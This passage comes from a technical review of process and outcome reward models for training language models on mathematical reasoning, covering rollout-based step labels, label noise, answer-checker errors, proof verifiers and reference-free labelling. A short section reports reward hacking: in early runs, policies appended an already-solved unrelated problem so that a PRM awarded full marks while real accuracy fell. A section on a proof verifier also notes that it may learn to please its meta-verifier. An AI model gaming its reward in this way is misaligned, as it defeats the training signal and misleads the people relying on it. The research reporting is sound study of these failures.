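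This kind of pessimism cannot explain everything Havrilla and colleagues saw. A 7-billion-parameter ORM rejected 42% of the correct solutions to GSM8K training questions, even though these solutions were finished and the policy had no steps left to get wrong. They treat this as a sign that the ORM overfitted to its policy. In a related test on one policy's solutions, an ORM trained on a different policy's solutions scored five or six points lower than an ORM trained on solutions from the policy being tested.

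Their alternative, the stepwise ORM or SORM, aims at value under an ideal policy, which would be 1 for a sound prefix. They approximate that policy by sampling eight rollouts per step from the actual one and using hard labels, much as Math-Shepherd does. They then make three corrections to the training data:

1. If a step has a positive label, every earlier step gets one too. A policy that can succeed from step 5 could, in principle, also have written steps 4 and 5 itself. This helps on hard problems, where the completer may succeed only when it starts near the end.
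2. A successful rollout counts only if the intermediate results computed so far reappear in its text. This guards against rollouts that ignore a flawed step and start again.
3. The data contain equal numbers of positive and negative labels at each prefix length. Otherwise the SORM learns that early steps are usually right and late ones usually wrong.

The first two corrections can also make labels worse. The hard labels in the earlier table were 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The first correction spreads positives backwards, which changes the label of step 5 from 0 to 1 even though the step is flawed, because the cancelling error at step 6 makes later rollouts succeed. Under the second correction, a rollout no longer counts as support for a sound step if it abandons that step and solves the problem another way.

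The results, in percent, cover GSM8K and SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems.

| Test and model size | Step accuracy, ORM | Step accuracy, SORM | Final-answer accuracy, ORM | Final-answer accuracy, SORM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 7B | 74 | 79 | 82 | 79 |
| GSM8K, 13B | 73 | 81 | 85 | 80 |
| SVAMP, 7B | 77 | 78 | 75 | 74 |
| SVAMP, 13B | 85 | 87 | 82 | 79 |

The SORM judged steps better than the ORM but was worse at predicting final answers. Havrilla and colleagues think the ORM predicts answers partly from hints such as the presence of division, which are associated with failure but don't identify an error. The smaller gain on SVAMP fits their account, since the policies solved more of those problems, so their value was closer to correctness.

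However, the same rollout procedure produced both the "true" step labels in this test and the SORM's training labels, which favours the SORM. In an appendix, Havrilla and colleagues compared the procedure's labels with their own hand labels for 64 GSM8K solutions and found that they agreed on 94% of 257 steps. A 6% error rate in the test labels could erase the eight-point gain only if the SORM matched the faulty label and the ORM matched the true one in at least two thirds of the errors. This probably happened in some cases, because the SORM was trained on labels with the same faults, but two thirds would be a lot. The check doesn't cover anything harder than GSM8K.

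The gain was also smaller when the models were used to help correct drafts. With the 13-billion-parameter models, local correction fixed 28.3% of wrong GSM8K drafts when the SORM located the errors, compared with 26.2% when the ORM did. The best system combined local corrections with complete rewrites and raised accuracy from 53% to 65%, but it used the ORM to choose among the candidates.

Since a low value can correctly predict that the policy will fail, Havrilla and colleagues also tried using value directly. They had a 7-billion-parameter model restart from the step with the highest estimated value instead of from the first error. This fixed 14% of wrong drafts, compared with 21% when the model used the SORM's error locations. They attribute the lower rate to noisy value estimates, so it's unclear whether accurate ones would have been more useful.

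### How many successes to require

A developer who uses hard labels must decide how many rollouts have to succeed before a step counts as correct. In the threshold test described earlier, Zhang and colleagues found that the most lenient rule worked best, which counts a step as wrong only if all eight rollouts fail.

To see why leniency can work better, suppose the completer succeeds 30% of the time from sound prefixes and 5% from flawed ones, and that 73% of steps are sound, roughly the share in PRM800K.

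| Successes required out of 8 | Sound steps labelled 0 | Flawed steps labelled 1 | All labels that are wrong | Sound ten-step solutions with every label right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 34% | 13% | 55% |
| 2 | 26% | 6% | 20% | 5% |
| 4 | 81% | under 0.1% | 59% | almost none |

Requiring two successes removes most of the false positives but increases the total number of wrong labels, because sound steps are much more common than unsound ones. The last column also matters because Zhang and colleagues delete every step after the first one labelled 0. A false negative at step 2 of a sound ten-step solution trains the PRM to treat that step as an error and removes the eight sound steps after it from the training data.

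The cost is that a third of the flawed steps in this example pass as correct. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that steps with positive labels but very few successful rollouts behave like negative steps with flipped labels, since the successes often come from a later correction. The paper models this noise by flipping each label with probability η. If q is the true probability that a step is correct, the average squared size of the training gradient at the best possible parameters is then proportional to

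(1 − 4η) · q(1 − q) + η

For q = 0.9, this rises from 0.09 without noise to about 0.22 at η = 0.2, and the increase provides no information about the step. The formula treats both kinds of error alike and assumes the same flip rate everywhere, so it can't be used to determine the best threshold. It does suggest that leaving steps with a single success out of training might be better than giving them either label.

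Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, used a stricter rule. They marked a step "[GOOD]" if at least half of its rollouts succeeded and "[BAD]" otherwise, then trained policies to write steps that matched a given mark. The policies often wrote valid steps after "[BAD]" and went on to reach the right answer. The paper concludes that the policies had not learned the distinction. The threshold may also have contributed, because it marks a sound step "[BAD]" if the policy usually fails afterwards.

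Soft labels avoid the threshold, but a soft label of 0.3 on a sound step is still a partial false negative. In the Qwen team's first trial, before any filtering, the PRM trained on hard labels scored slightly higher in best-of-8 than the one trained on soft labels (65.5% against 64.4%). Both PRMs rejected about 70% of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, so even the most lenient threshold left many false negatives.

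*SCAN* mixes the two kinds of label and adjusts for the strength of the completer. The method finds the first prefix from which every rollout fails. The two steps before it get soft labels, because the real error often lies just before that point, and earlier steps get the hard label 1. Each soft label is

label = min( share of successful rollouts / completer's success rate from scratch, 1 )

In the table of rollouts for Llama's attempt, step 5 is the first step after which all rollouts fail. Suppose the completer solves the equation from scratch 75% of the time. Dividing each step's success rate by 0.75 and capping the result at 1 gives step 3 a label of min(0.875/0.75, 1) = 1 and step 4, which loses the sign, a label of 0.125/0.75 = 0.17. The labels for the first five steps are then 1, 1, 1, 0.17 and 0, which is nearly ideal. But a completer that never tests for false roots has a success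 rate of 0 from scratch, and rescaling can't recover any information from a rate of 0. *SCAN* therefore labels only solutions to problems that the completer solves fairly often.

### What cleaner labels fix

The next table gives the percentage of flawed solutions in which several 7-billion-parameter PRMs locate the first error, and the percentage of sound solutions they accept, on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench.

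| Training labels | OlympiadBench, errors located | OlympiadBench, sound accepted | Omni-MATH, errors located | Omni-MATH, sound accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, Qwen team | 12.7 | 41.3 | 12.1 | 54.4 |
| Rollouts, noise-aware study | 12.6 | 60.1 | 12.9 | 54.6 |
| Same, repairs discounted | 22.5 | 61.2 | 20.8 | 55.7 |
| Same, labels also revised | 35.8 | 60.5 | 32.9 | 61.9 |
| *SCAN*, 101,000 samples | 44.9 | 45.4 | 41.6 | 52.7 |
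| Rollouts confirmed by a judge | 55.7 | 85.5 | 55.2 | 83.0 |
| Human annotators | 35.7 | 87.3 | 29.8 | 86.1 |

A PRM can reject many sound solutions without being wrong about many steps. If it wrongly flags 5% of sound steps, independently of each other, it rejects about 40% of sound ten-step solutions. Cleaning the rollout labels made the PRMs much better at finding errors but hardly changed how many sound solutions they accepted. The *SCAN* model rejects more than half of the sound OlympiadBench solutions, even though its average F1 over the whole benchmark is 56.8, almost the same as the 56.5 of the model trained on human labels.

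*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* attributes the difference to the evidence in the rollouts. A judge can see a completer correct an earlier mistake, but a failed rollout contains no comparable evidence about whether the earlier step was sound. The method therefore leaves false negatives to its second stage, in which the PRM revises its own training labels. That stage raised acceptance by six points on Omni-MATH and lowered it slightly on OlympiadBench.

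Correcting the labels can still help on individual steps. In one solution to a subtraction in base 3, the PRM trained on raw labels gave the correct conversion of 212 to 23 only 40.3 out of 100. The score was 90.6 after the repair filter and 89.1 after the revisions. Oddly, most of the improvement came from the filter, although it can only lower labels. Perhaps fewer false positives elsewhere helped the PRM learn what a sound step looks like.

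The PRM trained on judge-confirmed labels accepts about as many sound solutions as the PRM trained on human labels. Its training data also differ in other ways, but the result suggests that reducing false negatives on hard problems requires a second source of labels based on reading the steps.

### Right answers that the checker rejects

Rule-based checkers compare answers by parsing and rewriting them, and can miss equivalent forms. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of 0.5π and 90°, which are the same angle.

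Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured how often a checker rejects correct answers. They sampled four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 of the responses that gave an answer in the required format. Two language models agreed that 87,000 of these, or 38.5%, were right, and a manual review of 200 of them found only one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all responses. The 87,000 make up less than 9% of the roughly one million responses sampled.

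The most common cause was ordinary language in one answer but not the other, followed by formatting and then notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known answers in equivalent forms and found more trivial causes. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the forms they were meant to handle. With the Math-Verify library's default configuration, 93% of the failures came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. Real solutions don't contain these variants in equal numbers, so the percentages are not error rates for actual training.

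During reinforcement learning on 5,000 hard problems, about 20% of rollouts were right answers that Prime Verifier rejected. GRPO learns only from differences between responses to the same problem, so if one of eight responses is right and the verifier rejects it, all eight get 0 and the policy learns nothing from that problem. Early in training, Prime Verifier accepted no responses for 50% of problems, compared with 35% for the language models. If two of the eight responses are right and the verifier accepts only one, training makes the rejected solution less likely, because its advantage is 0 − 0.125 = −0.125 (before GRPO's usual rescaling). If the verifier had accepted both, that advantage would have been 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

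The remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that reviews only the answers Prime Verifier rejects. It increases the resources needed for training by about 6%. The table compares the final accuracy, in percent, of policies trained with and without TinyV. Xu and colleagues built HardVerify-Math from problems whose answers are hard to check, and used language models to grade the policies' answers to it.

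| Policy and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH500 | AMC | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Prime Verifier | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Prime Verifier | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

The gains of 10 and 6 points on HardVerify-Math are substantial, but the average gain on the other three benchmarks is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second. Most of the 1.6 points comes from AMC, a small set of American competition problems. Xu and colleagues chose training problems on which the checker was known to fail, so the gains from a typical training set would probably be smaller.

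TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so any error it introduces is a false positive. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) shows this risk with a larger judge, OpenAI's o3, which recognised equivalent answers that rule-based checkers missed but also accepted partly correct sets of solutions. Lenient rules can also accept wrong answers. One checker in Xin's audit allows a relative error of one in 10,000, so it accepts 10,001 when the answer is 10,000.

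Noise in the reward does not always do much harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) deliberately corrupted the rewards of a model learning to write short programs. With up to 20% noise, its average score stayed within one point of the score it reached without noise, although the confidence intervals allow for larger losses. But they drew new errors each time, and in these runs they inverted the rewards of all the responses to a problem together. Plesner and colleagues note that such experiments don't model persistent blind spots, and a checker that always rejects "x ∈ {5}" has one.

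Random and systematic checker errors also affect rollout labels differently. If 75% of rollouts from step 3 reach the right answer and the checker randomly rejects one right answer in five, the apparent value falls to 0.6, but the chance that all eight rollouts are marked wrong is still below 0.1%. If the checker instead rejects the form in which the completer always writes this answer, every prefix gets the label 0. OmegaPRM's question filter would drop such a problem, because the completer never seems to solve it. Without that filter, the labels train the PRM to mark the first step of every sound solution to the problem as an error.

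### Unusual but valid approaches

The equation can also be solved by a shorter method that involves no squaring and so doesn't produce the false root. As x grows, the left side rises and √(11 − 2x) + 4 falls, so the two sides can be equal at most once. Substituting x = 5 shows that they are equal there, so 5 is the only solution.

A completer that has mostly seen such equations solved by squaring may fail to continue from the first sentence. If it goes back to squaring and doesn't test its roots, it answers "5 and 1", and a good first step gets the label 0. A PRM trained on many such labels will score routine openings higher. When best-of-N ranks solutions by their lowest step score, one low score can rule out the whole solution. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes the unusual opening less often and gets less practice at finishing it. If developers then use the updated policy as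 the completer, the unusual opening will be labeled 0 even more often in the next round.

The policies may have little variety to lose. In their reinforcement learning paper, Havrilla and colleagues found that their models explored little beyond the solutions they could already produce before that training. Steering a weak policy away from an approach it can't finish may even raise its accuracy in the short run. *GLoRe* gives the example of a model that struggles to divide by a fraction and does better if it starts again with a different method, even though every step so far is valid.

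If an unusual solution ends in the right answer, a developer can partly fix this problem with little extra computation by counting the solution itself as a successful rollout from each of its prefixes, which gives every step a positive hard label. The first of the SORM's corrections has this effect when the last step has a positive label. However, spurious solutions get positive labels too. The running example, the variant of Llama's attempt that rejects 1 and answers 5, would get seven of them, just as it would from an ORM. The remedy also doesn't help when an attempt has an unusual opening and goes wrong later, because the opening's label still depends on whether the completer can finish the argument. None of these studies measures how much more often rollouts mark sound steps as errors in rare approaches than in common ones.

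## How strongly the scores depend on the final answer

Besta and colleagues also criticized O-PRMs for relying too much on the final answer. This could mean that a PRM's score for a solution mostly reflects the last step, which contains the answer. It could mean that the usual tests score PRMs on picking right answers, regardless of how the solutions reached them. Or it could mean that the training method works only on problems whose answers a program can check. That last claim is true by definition, since an outcome label needs an answer to check, but it leaves open what could replace the answer.

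### Where the lowest score falls

Zhang and colleagues checked which step PRMs scored lowest in solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. For four public PRMs (Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two EurusPRMs), it was the final step in over 40% of solutions. The share was much lower for the Qwen team's own PRMs, which were trained on judge-confirmed labels. Best-of-N often ranks solutions by the minimum or product of their step scores, and one very low score dominates both. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tuning PRMs for best-of-N has made them behave more like ORMs.

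However, much of the 40% could come from accurate value estimates. An ideal value model would give its lowest score to the final step of every solution with a wrong answer, because the chance of success is zero once the wrong answer is written. In a solution with a right answer, the final step would score 1 and the lowest score would come earlier. Majority voting over eight of these solutions got 66.2% of problems right on average, so probably a third or more of the individual solutions were wrong.

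Llama's attempt to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4 has the same pattern. Both PRMs in the first table gave their lowest score to step 7. But PQM's score had already dropped from 0.482 to 0.004 at step 4, where Llama lost the minus sign, and then declined only slightly, to 0.001. Counting where the minimum falls would make this look like dependence on the final step, even though PQM's score fell as soon as the error appeared. The position of the largest drop would be more informative.

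A more direct test is to change the steps and keep the answer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, did this with ORMs, which we would expect to rely on the answer more than PRMs do. They replaced all the steps before the last one with steps from other solutions. The ORMs became much worse at predicting whether the answer was right, and the drop was larger for the 7-billion-parameter ORMs than for the 1.5-billion-parameter ones. This shows that the ORMs' scores don't depend only on the answer, but it doesn't prove that the ORMs check the steps, because the mismatched text may have thrown them off simply by being incoherent.

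### Last score, product or minimum

How much the last step's score should count depends on what the step scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, given that the earlier ones are, then the product of the scores is the probability that the whole solution is correct, and the minimum is the score of its weakest step. The last score alone could miss an error in the middle. It is especially unreliable for PRMs trained on PRM800K, because the labels stop at the first error, so the PRM isn't trained to score the steps after one.

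Scores learned from rollouts are different, because they all estimate the same quantity, the chance that the solution ends in the right answer. Each score takes in one more step than the one before, so the last has the most information. Multiplying the scores counts the same doubt several times. Here are two four-step solutions to one problem, with invented values:

| Solution | Step scores | Last | Product | Minimum |
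|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual opening, right answer | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.09 | 0.2 |
| Routine opening, wrong answer | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.12 | 0.4 |

Ranking the solutions by their last score selects the right answer, while ranking them by the product or the minimum selects the wrong one. The score of 0.2 may have been a fair estimate after the first step, if the completer seldom reaches the correct answer from there, but it is out of date once the solution is complete.

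Zhang and colleagues report that this holds in practice: the last score worked clearly better for several rollout-trained PRMs, and the product or minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels. The detailed results in their appendix are less tidy. These are average best-of-8 accuracies, in percent, for three public PRMs trained by the Math-Shepherd method:

| PRM | Last | Product | Minimum |
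|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

The last score isn't the best choice for any of them. Gadetsky and colleagues found an exception in the other direction, where the last score did slightly better than the product even though their PRM learns to judge correctness. The theory is sound, but the differences are small enough that a developer should probably test all three.

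### What best-of-N rewards

Best-of-N evaluation scores a PRM only on whether the solutions it selects have the correct final answer. Selecting the running example, which reaches the correct answer of 5 through two cancelling errors, counts as much as selecting a flawless solution.

A PRM that detects such errors can even score lower than one that doesn't. Suppose a hard problem has eight candidate solutions, of which three reach the right answer through flawed reasoning and five reach wrong answers. A PRM that is good at predicting whether the final answer is right will pick one of the three and score a point. A PRM that is good at judging whether the steps are correct will give all eight low scores, and if its choice among them is no better than random, it will pick a right answer three times in eight. Since about half of the right answers on ProcessBench's hardest set rest on flawed reasoning,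 this situation can't be rare on problems of that kind.

Zhang and colleagues use this bias to explain why best-of-8 and ProcessBench ranked their label sources in opposite orders. The next table adds their other reward models. All the solutions come from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The best-of-N columns give average accuracy in percent, over seven benchmarks for N = 8 and six for N = 64.

| Reward model | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 | Best-of-64 |
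|---|---|---|---|
| PRM, rollouts (Math-Shepherd dataset), 7B | 28.9 | 64.3 | 54.9 |
| PRM, rollouts (Qwen team's data), 7B | 40.1 | 65.9 | not reported |
| PRM, model judge, 7B | 46.5 | 65.3 | not reported |
| PRM, human labels, 7B | 56.5 | 64.9 | 55.2 |
| PRM, rollouts confirmed by a judge, 7B | 73.5 | 67.6 | 56.1 |
| PRM, rollouts confirmed by a judge, 72B | 78.3 | 69.3 | 59.2 |
| ORM, 72B | 38.9 | 68.9 | 60.5 |
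| Majority vote | none | 66.2 | 56.3 |

The reversal appears only in the second, third and fourth rows. The PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset comes last on both tests, so PRMs trained on rollout labels don't consistently beat those trained on human labels at best-of-8. When a 72-billion-parameter policy wrote the solutions instead, the PRMs trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset and on human labels scored almost the same, at 69.5% and 69.4%.

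The evidence is clearer that best-of-N results barely reflect a PRM's ability to find errors. The 72-billion-parameter PRM leads the ORM of the same size by 39 points on ProcessBench, but by only 0.4 points on best-of-8, and it trails by 1.3 points on best-of-64. Gadetsky and colleagues compared ten PRMs on best-of-8 over three benchmarks, and all ten averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B scored 60.4% and the 7-billion-parameter PRM with judge-confirmed labels scored 60.6%, although their ProcessBench scores are 31.5 and 73.5. Gadetsky and colleagues ranked solutions by the score of the last step, which may have lowered the judge-confirmed PRM's result. Zhang and colleagues ranked them by the product of the step scores and found a gap of 3.4 points between the same two PRMs on seven benchmarks.

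The same verdict can also count as a success on one test and a failure on another. Lee and colleagues studied the 521 ProcessBench solutions (15.3% of the benchmark) that contain an error but still end in the right answer. Zhang and colleagues used the same solutions to test whether PRMs detect errors. Lee and colleagues treat them as recoveries, in which the solver makes a mistake and then corrects it, so they count a PRM as wrong if it rejects one. PRMs did badly on these solutions, and larger PRMs did worse than smaller ones. Some of the solutions may well be recoveries, but a solution can reach the right answer without one, as in the running example, where no step restores the sign. The larger PRMs may have done worse because they are better at detecting errors.

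### Proofs without a short answer

Proof problems usually have no final answer to compare, and most proofs are written in ordinary prose, which a formal proof checker can't read.

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, replaced the answer check with expert judgement. They collected 17,503 proof problems from online competition archives and had a language model write proofs. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 if the proof was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. A second language model, the verifier, then learned to list the problems in a proof and give it a score. Its reward, provided that it kept to the required format, was

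score reward = 1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

This is still one label for a whole solution, so a verifier can still be rewarded for the right score when its reasoning is wrong. Suppose the running example is a proof that 5 is the only solution, and the experts give it 0. If the verifier also gives it 0, but because it wrongly claims that squaring both sides of an equation is never allowed, it gets the full reward.

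Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses, and trained a meta-verifier to check whether the listed problems exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's score reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an analysis that invents problems now gets little or no reward. The meta-verifier's average rating of analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores remained just as accurate. Because the meta-verifier's ratings were also part of the training reward, some of the gain may only mean that the verifier learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

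The verifier then served as the reward model for training a proof writer. As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find, so Shao and colleagues automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier votes on every analysis that reports a problem. A proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it if the vote upholds enough analyses with that score. It gets 1 if the vote upholds no reported problem, and otherwise goes to an expert or is discarded. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced the human annotators entirely. Shao and colleagues say that its labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

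The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. Experts graded these proofs. For each problem, the model started from 64 proofs with 64 analyses of each, and refined the best ones for up to 16 rounds. Training on whole-solution labels can evidently work without a short answer, but people had to read proofs to start the process. This training replaces the outcome label but not the PRM, because it produced no step labels.

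### Step labels without a reference answer

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) sampled eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times without seeing the reference answer, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. They trained 14-billion-parameter PRMs on these labels and compared them with PRMs trained on two other sets of labels from Qwen3-32B. The table gives average F1 on ProcessBench.

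| How Qwen3-32B labelled the steps | PRM that gives only verdicts | PRM that also writes reasons |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| With the reference answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Majority of 16 readings | 67.5 | 65.7 |

Rahman and colleagues argue that a reference answer biases the reader, who then approves flawed steps in solutions that match it and rejects sound steps in solutions that don't. In the running example, a reader who knows that the answer is 5 might overlook the lost minus sign. Even so, the reference-guided version scored 2.5 and 3.4 points higher than a single reading without the answer. The majority vote used 16 readings and the reference-guided version apparently used one, so the extra readings may account for the vote's whole lead. A vote among 16 readings that all include the answer would show whether they do.

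The voting seems to help. Rahman and colleagues labelled 788 steps by hand, without seeing the model's labels, and agreed with the majority vote on 89% of them and with a single reading on 76%. But voting can only remove errors that vary from one reading to the next, so if Qwen3-32B misjudges a step in most of its readings, the majority label is wrong too.

A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the PRM that writes reasons averaged 47.4% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for one trained on checked final answers. In early runs, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The PRM judged the appended problem and awarded full marks, while real accuracy fell to nearly zero. Strict rules on solution format stopped this. The trick would have failed against a program that compares the final answer with the known one, so training without a reference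 answer removes a safeguard.

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) plant errors themselves instead of judging solutions, so they know where the first error is whatever the final answer turns out to be. A symbolic prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed logical rules, first builds a correct chain of reasoning. Their method then corrupts one step, and for most types of error the prover confirms that the corrupted conclusion doesn't follow from the steps before it. The prover recomputes the rest of the chain as though the corrupted step were true, and the method translates both chains into ordinary language. For the equation, this would mean dropping the minus sign at step 4 and working correctly from there to the roots 5 ± 2√5.

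In best-of-8 selection on seven logical reasoning benchmarks, PRMs trained on these chains averaged 0.591 with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.615 with Qwen-2.5-7B, up from 0.528 and 0.567 for the same models without this training. The best rival PRMs scored 0.575 and 0.610, so the lead over them is much smaller. The skill transferred poorly to mathematics. With 20,000 training examples, F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 19.2, still below the 28.9 of the PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd dataset. The planted errors come from a fixed set of templates and probably look quite different from the mistakes language models make in algebra.

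The PRM of Gadetsky and colleagues needs neither answers nor planted errors. They write a plus sign after each step up to a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself, then read off how probable a language model finds those signs. Suppose the model gives the plus sign a probability of 0.9 after each of the first three steps of Llama's attempt, and 0.4 after step 4. The hypothesis that step 4 is the first error scores 0.9³ × 0.6 = 0.44. If the plus sign then gets 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 after the last three steps, the hypothesis that there is no error scores only 0.04. (These probabilities are invented.)

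Gadetsky and colleagues score a batch of solutions together, so that the model can use its verdicts on some as context for others, and train a PRM to find the most plausible set of error positions. The score can be very high when every solution in the batch has the same verdict, regardless of the actual errors, so they had to add a correction. On ProcessBench, their unsupervised PRM averaged 48.4, compared with 37.2 for the same language model scoring solutions one at a time. The Qwen team's PRMs averaged 56.5 with human labels and 40.1 with rollout labels, which relied on known answers to hundreds of thousands of problems. The comparison with the Qwen team's PRMs isn't quite fair, because they have 7 billion parameters and the unsupervised PRM has 14 billion.

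Majority voting and the unsupervised PRM depend on what a language model has already learned about mathematics, and training on planted errors depends on how well the templates match real mistakes. The studies don't show how well these methods work on problems without a checkable answer. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, validated theirs only on mathematics problems with known answers, so they could compare it with training that uses those answers.

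### Fourteen subjects and a debugging task

Most of the evidence that PRMs beat ORMs comes from mathematics. Lee and colleagues compared them on MMLU-Pro, which has ten-option multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, including law, health and history. They tested two versions of each, one that only gives a score and one that writes out its reasoning first. In mathematics, with human step labels, the score-only PRM beat the score-only ORM, as in earlier work. Across all 14 subjects, the two score-only models were about equal. The PRM that writes out its reasoning did poorly, while the ORM that does so performed best, regardless of which of four models had written the solutions.

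Lee and colleagues blame the quality of the labels and the length of the solutions, since a longer solution gives a PRM more chances to reject a sound step. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the errors, a PRM's error grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an ORM's need not grow. The data only partly fit this result. The PRM that writes out its reasoning gained less over majority voting in subjects with longer solutions (a correlation of −0.61), but the score-only PRM's gain was almost unrelated to solution length (−0.06).

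The PRM that writes out its reasoning was also trained on much less data. Lee and colleagues kept a written check for training only if its verdicts matched the labels. This filter removed long solutions disproportionately because they have many step labels to match. It left 94,156 checks for this PRM and 171,780 for the corresponding ORM.

The result is a reason for caution about PRMs outside mathematics, but it is little evidence about O-PRMs in particular, because the step labels came from a 70-billion-parameter language model's judgments, not from rollouts. The tests also counted only final answers, which favours ORMs. Guessing among ten options succeeds one time in ten, so a correct multiple-choice answer is weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct whole number or formula in mathematics.

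Software offers a more informative kind of outcome. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment*, Gan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train models to write tests for faulty programs. Each test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should produce. Running the faulty program and a correct one on the input shows whether the test exposes the bug and whether the expected output is right. The model explains the bug, designs the input and works out the expected output, and a PRM scores these steps.

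The PRM's labels measure progress, using eight rollouts per step. A step counts as good if the success rate after it is at least 0.9 times the rate before it. If the earlier rate is zero, or there is no earlier step, the new rate must be at least 0.5. For the rollout counts in the earlier table, this gives the first six steps of Llama's attempt the labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1. The success rate falls from 0.875 to 0.125 when the minus sign is lost, so the rule marks that step as bad, an error the ordinary hard label missed. It still marks the wrong factorisation at step 6 as good, because the errors cancel and the success rate rises from 0 to 0.75.

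Gan and colleagues then had a language-model judge label the same steps, and kept a solution only if the two sets of labels agreed on every step. This left 42% of the solutions, about the same share as the Qwen team's filter kept. They also checked 450 step labels from held-out examples by hand and corrected 46 of them (10.2%), even though a program could verify the outcome in two separate respects and a judge had screened the labels. Some of those corrections may reflect the difference between progress and correctness. The trained PRM agreed with the corrected labels on 77.1% of steps.

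The study also compared ways of combining step scores into an extra reward for reinforcement learning. The share of tests that exposed the bug and predicted the right output was 25.2% without the PRM, 23.8% with the last score, 24.7% with the mean, 25.9% with the product and 26.8% with the minimum. The last score did worst, as we would expect if the judge's screening has made these labels closer to correctness than to value. But the test set has only 437 tasks, so a difference of one percentage point is four or five tests.

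### When success is the right target

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) argues that outcome labels are better than step labels for guided decoding, in which a model scores several partial solutions and the policy continues the highest-scoring ones. The scores should measure how likely each partial solution is to reach the right answer. Step correctness doesn't measure this, because a step can be true but useless. From x = √(11 − 2x) + 4, a policy could write "so x is at least 4", or it could isolate the root and square both sides. Both steps are correct, but the second gets much closer to an answer. Annotators could also label steps for helpfulness, but that would make step labels even more expensive, while outcome labels need only the final answer.

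Zhang and colleagues, who argue that a PRM should judge correctness, largely concede this point. In their greedy search, the policy proposed eight candidates for each step and kept the one that the PRM scored highest. With the 72-billion-parameter PRM, the search averaged 66.6% over seven benchmarks. An ORM of the same size reached 66.5% by picking among eight finished solutions. Zhang and colleagues note that the step that looks most correct may not lead to the right answer, and they suggest using value models, or a combination of values and correctness scores, for search. Their experiment included no value model trained on the same data, so it is consistent with the argument in *OVM* but doesn't really test it.

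Gadetsky and colleagues conclude that a PRM can be useful without locating errors precisely. Their unsupervised PRM supports this, since it trails the best PRMs on ProcessBench but matches them on best-of-8. Using it as a reward also raised a small policy's average accuracy by four points more than using checked final answers did. But best-of-8 and policy accuracy both measure only whether answers are right, so they would miss any harm from flawed reasoning. These results support the narrower conclusion that precise error-finding isn't necessary for getting answers right.

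The disagreement is therefore about what the solution is for. A search guided by value would continue from step 6 of the running example, where two errors have cancelled and six of the eight rollouts in the earlier table succeed. That is good enough for someone who only needs a number that satisfies the equation. But anyone who needs to know that there are no other solutions has to rely on the steps, and the prefix's value does not show that two of them are wrong.

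## Using both signals in reinforcement learning

When reinforcement learning uses only final answers, a seven-step solution receives a single reward. A developer who also has step scores can reward the policy for each step. Whether this helps depends mostly on how each step's reward is calculated.

### Rewarding the change in value

Let Vₜ be the value, under some fixed policy, of the prefix that ends with step t, and let V₀ be the value of the bare problem. After the last step nothing remains to be written, so Vₙ is the outcome label z. Suppose each step earns the change it makes:

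step reward = Vₜ − Vₜ₋₁

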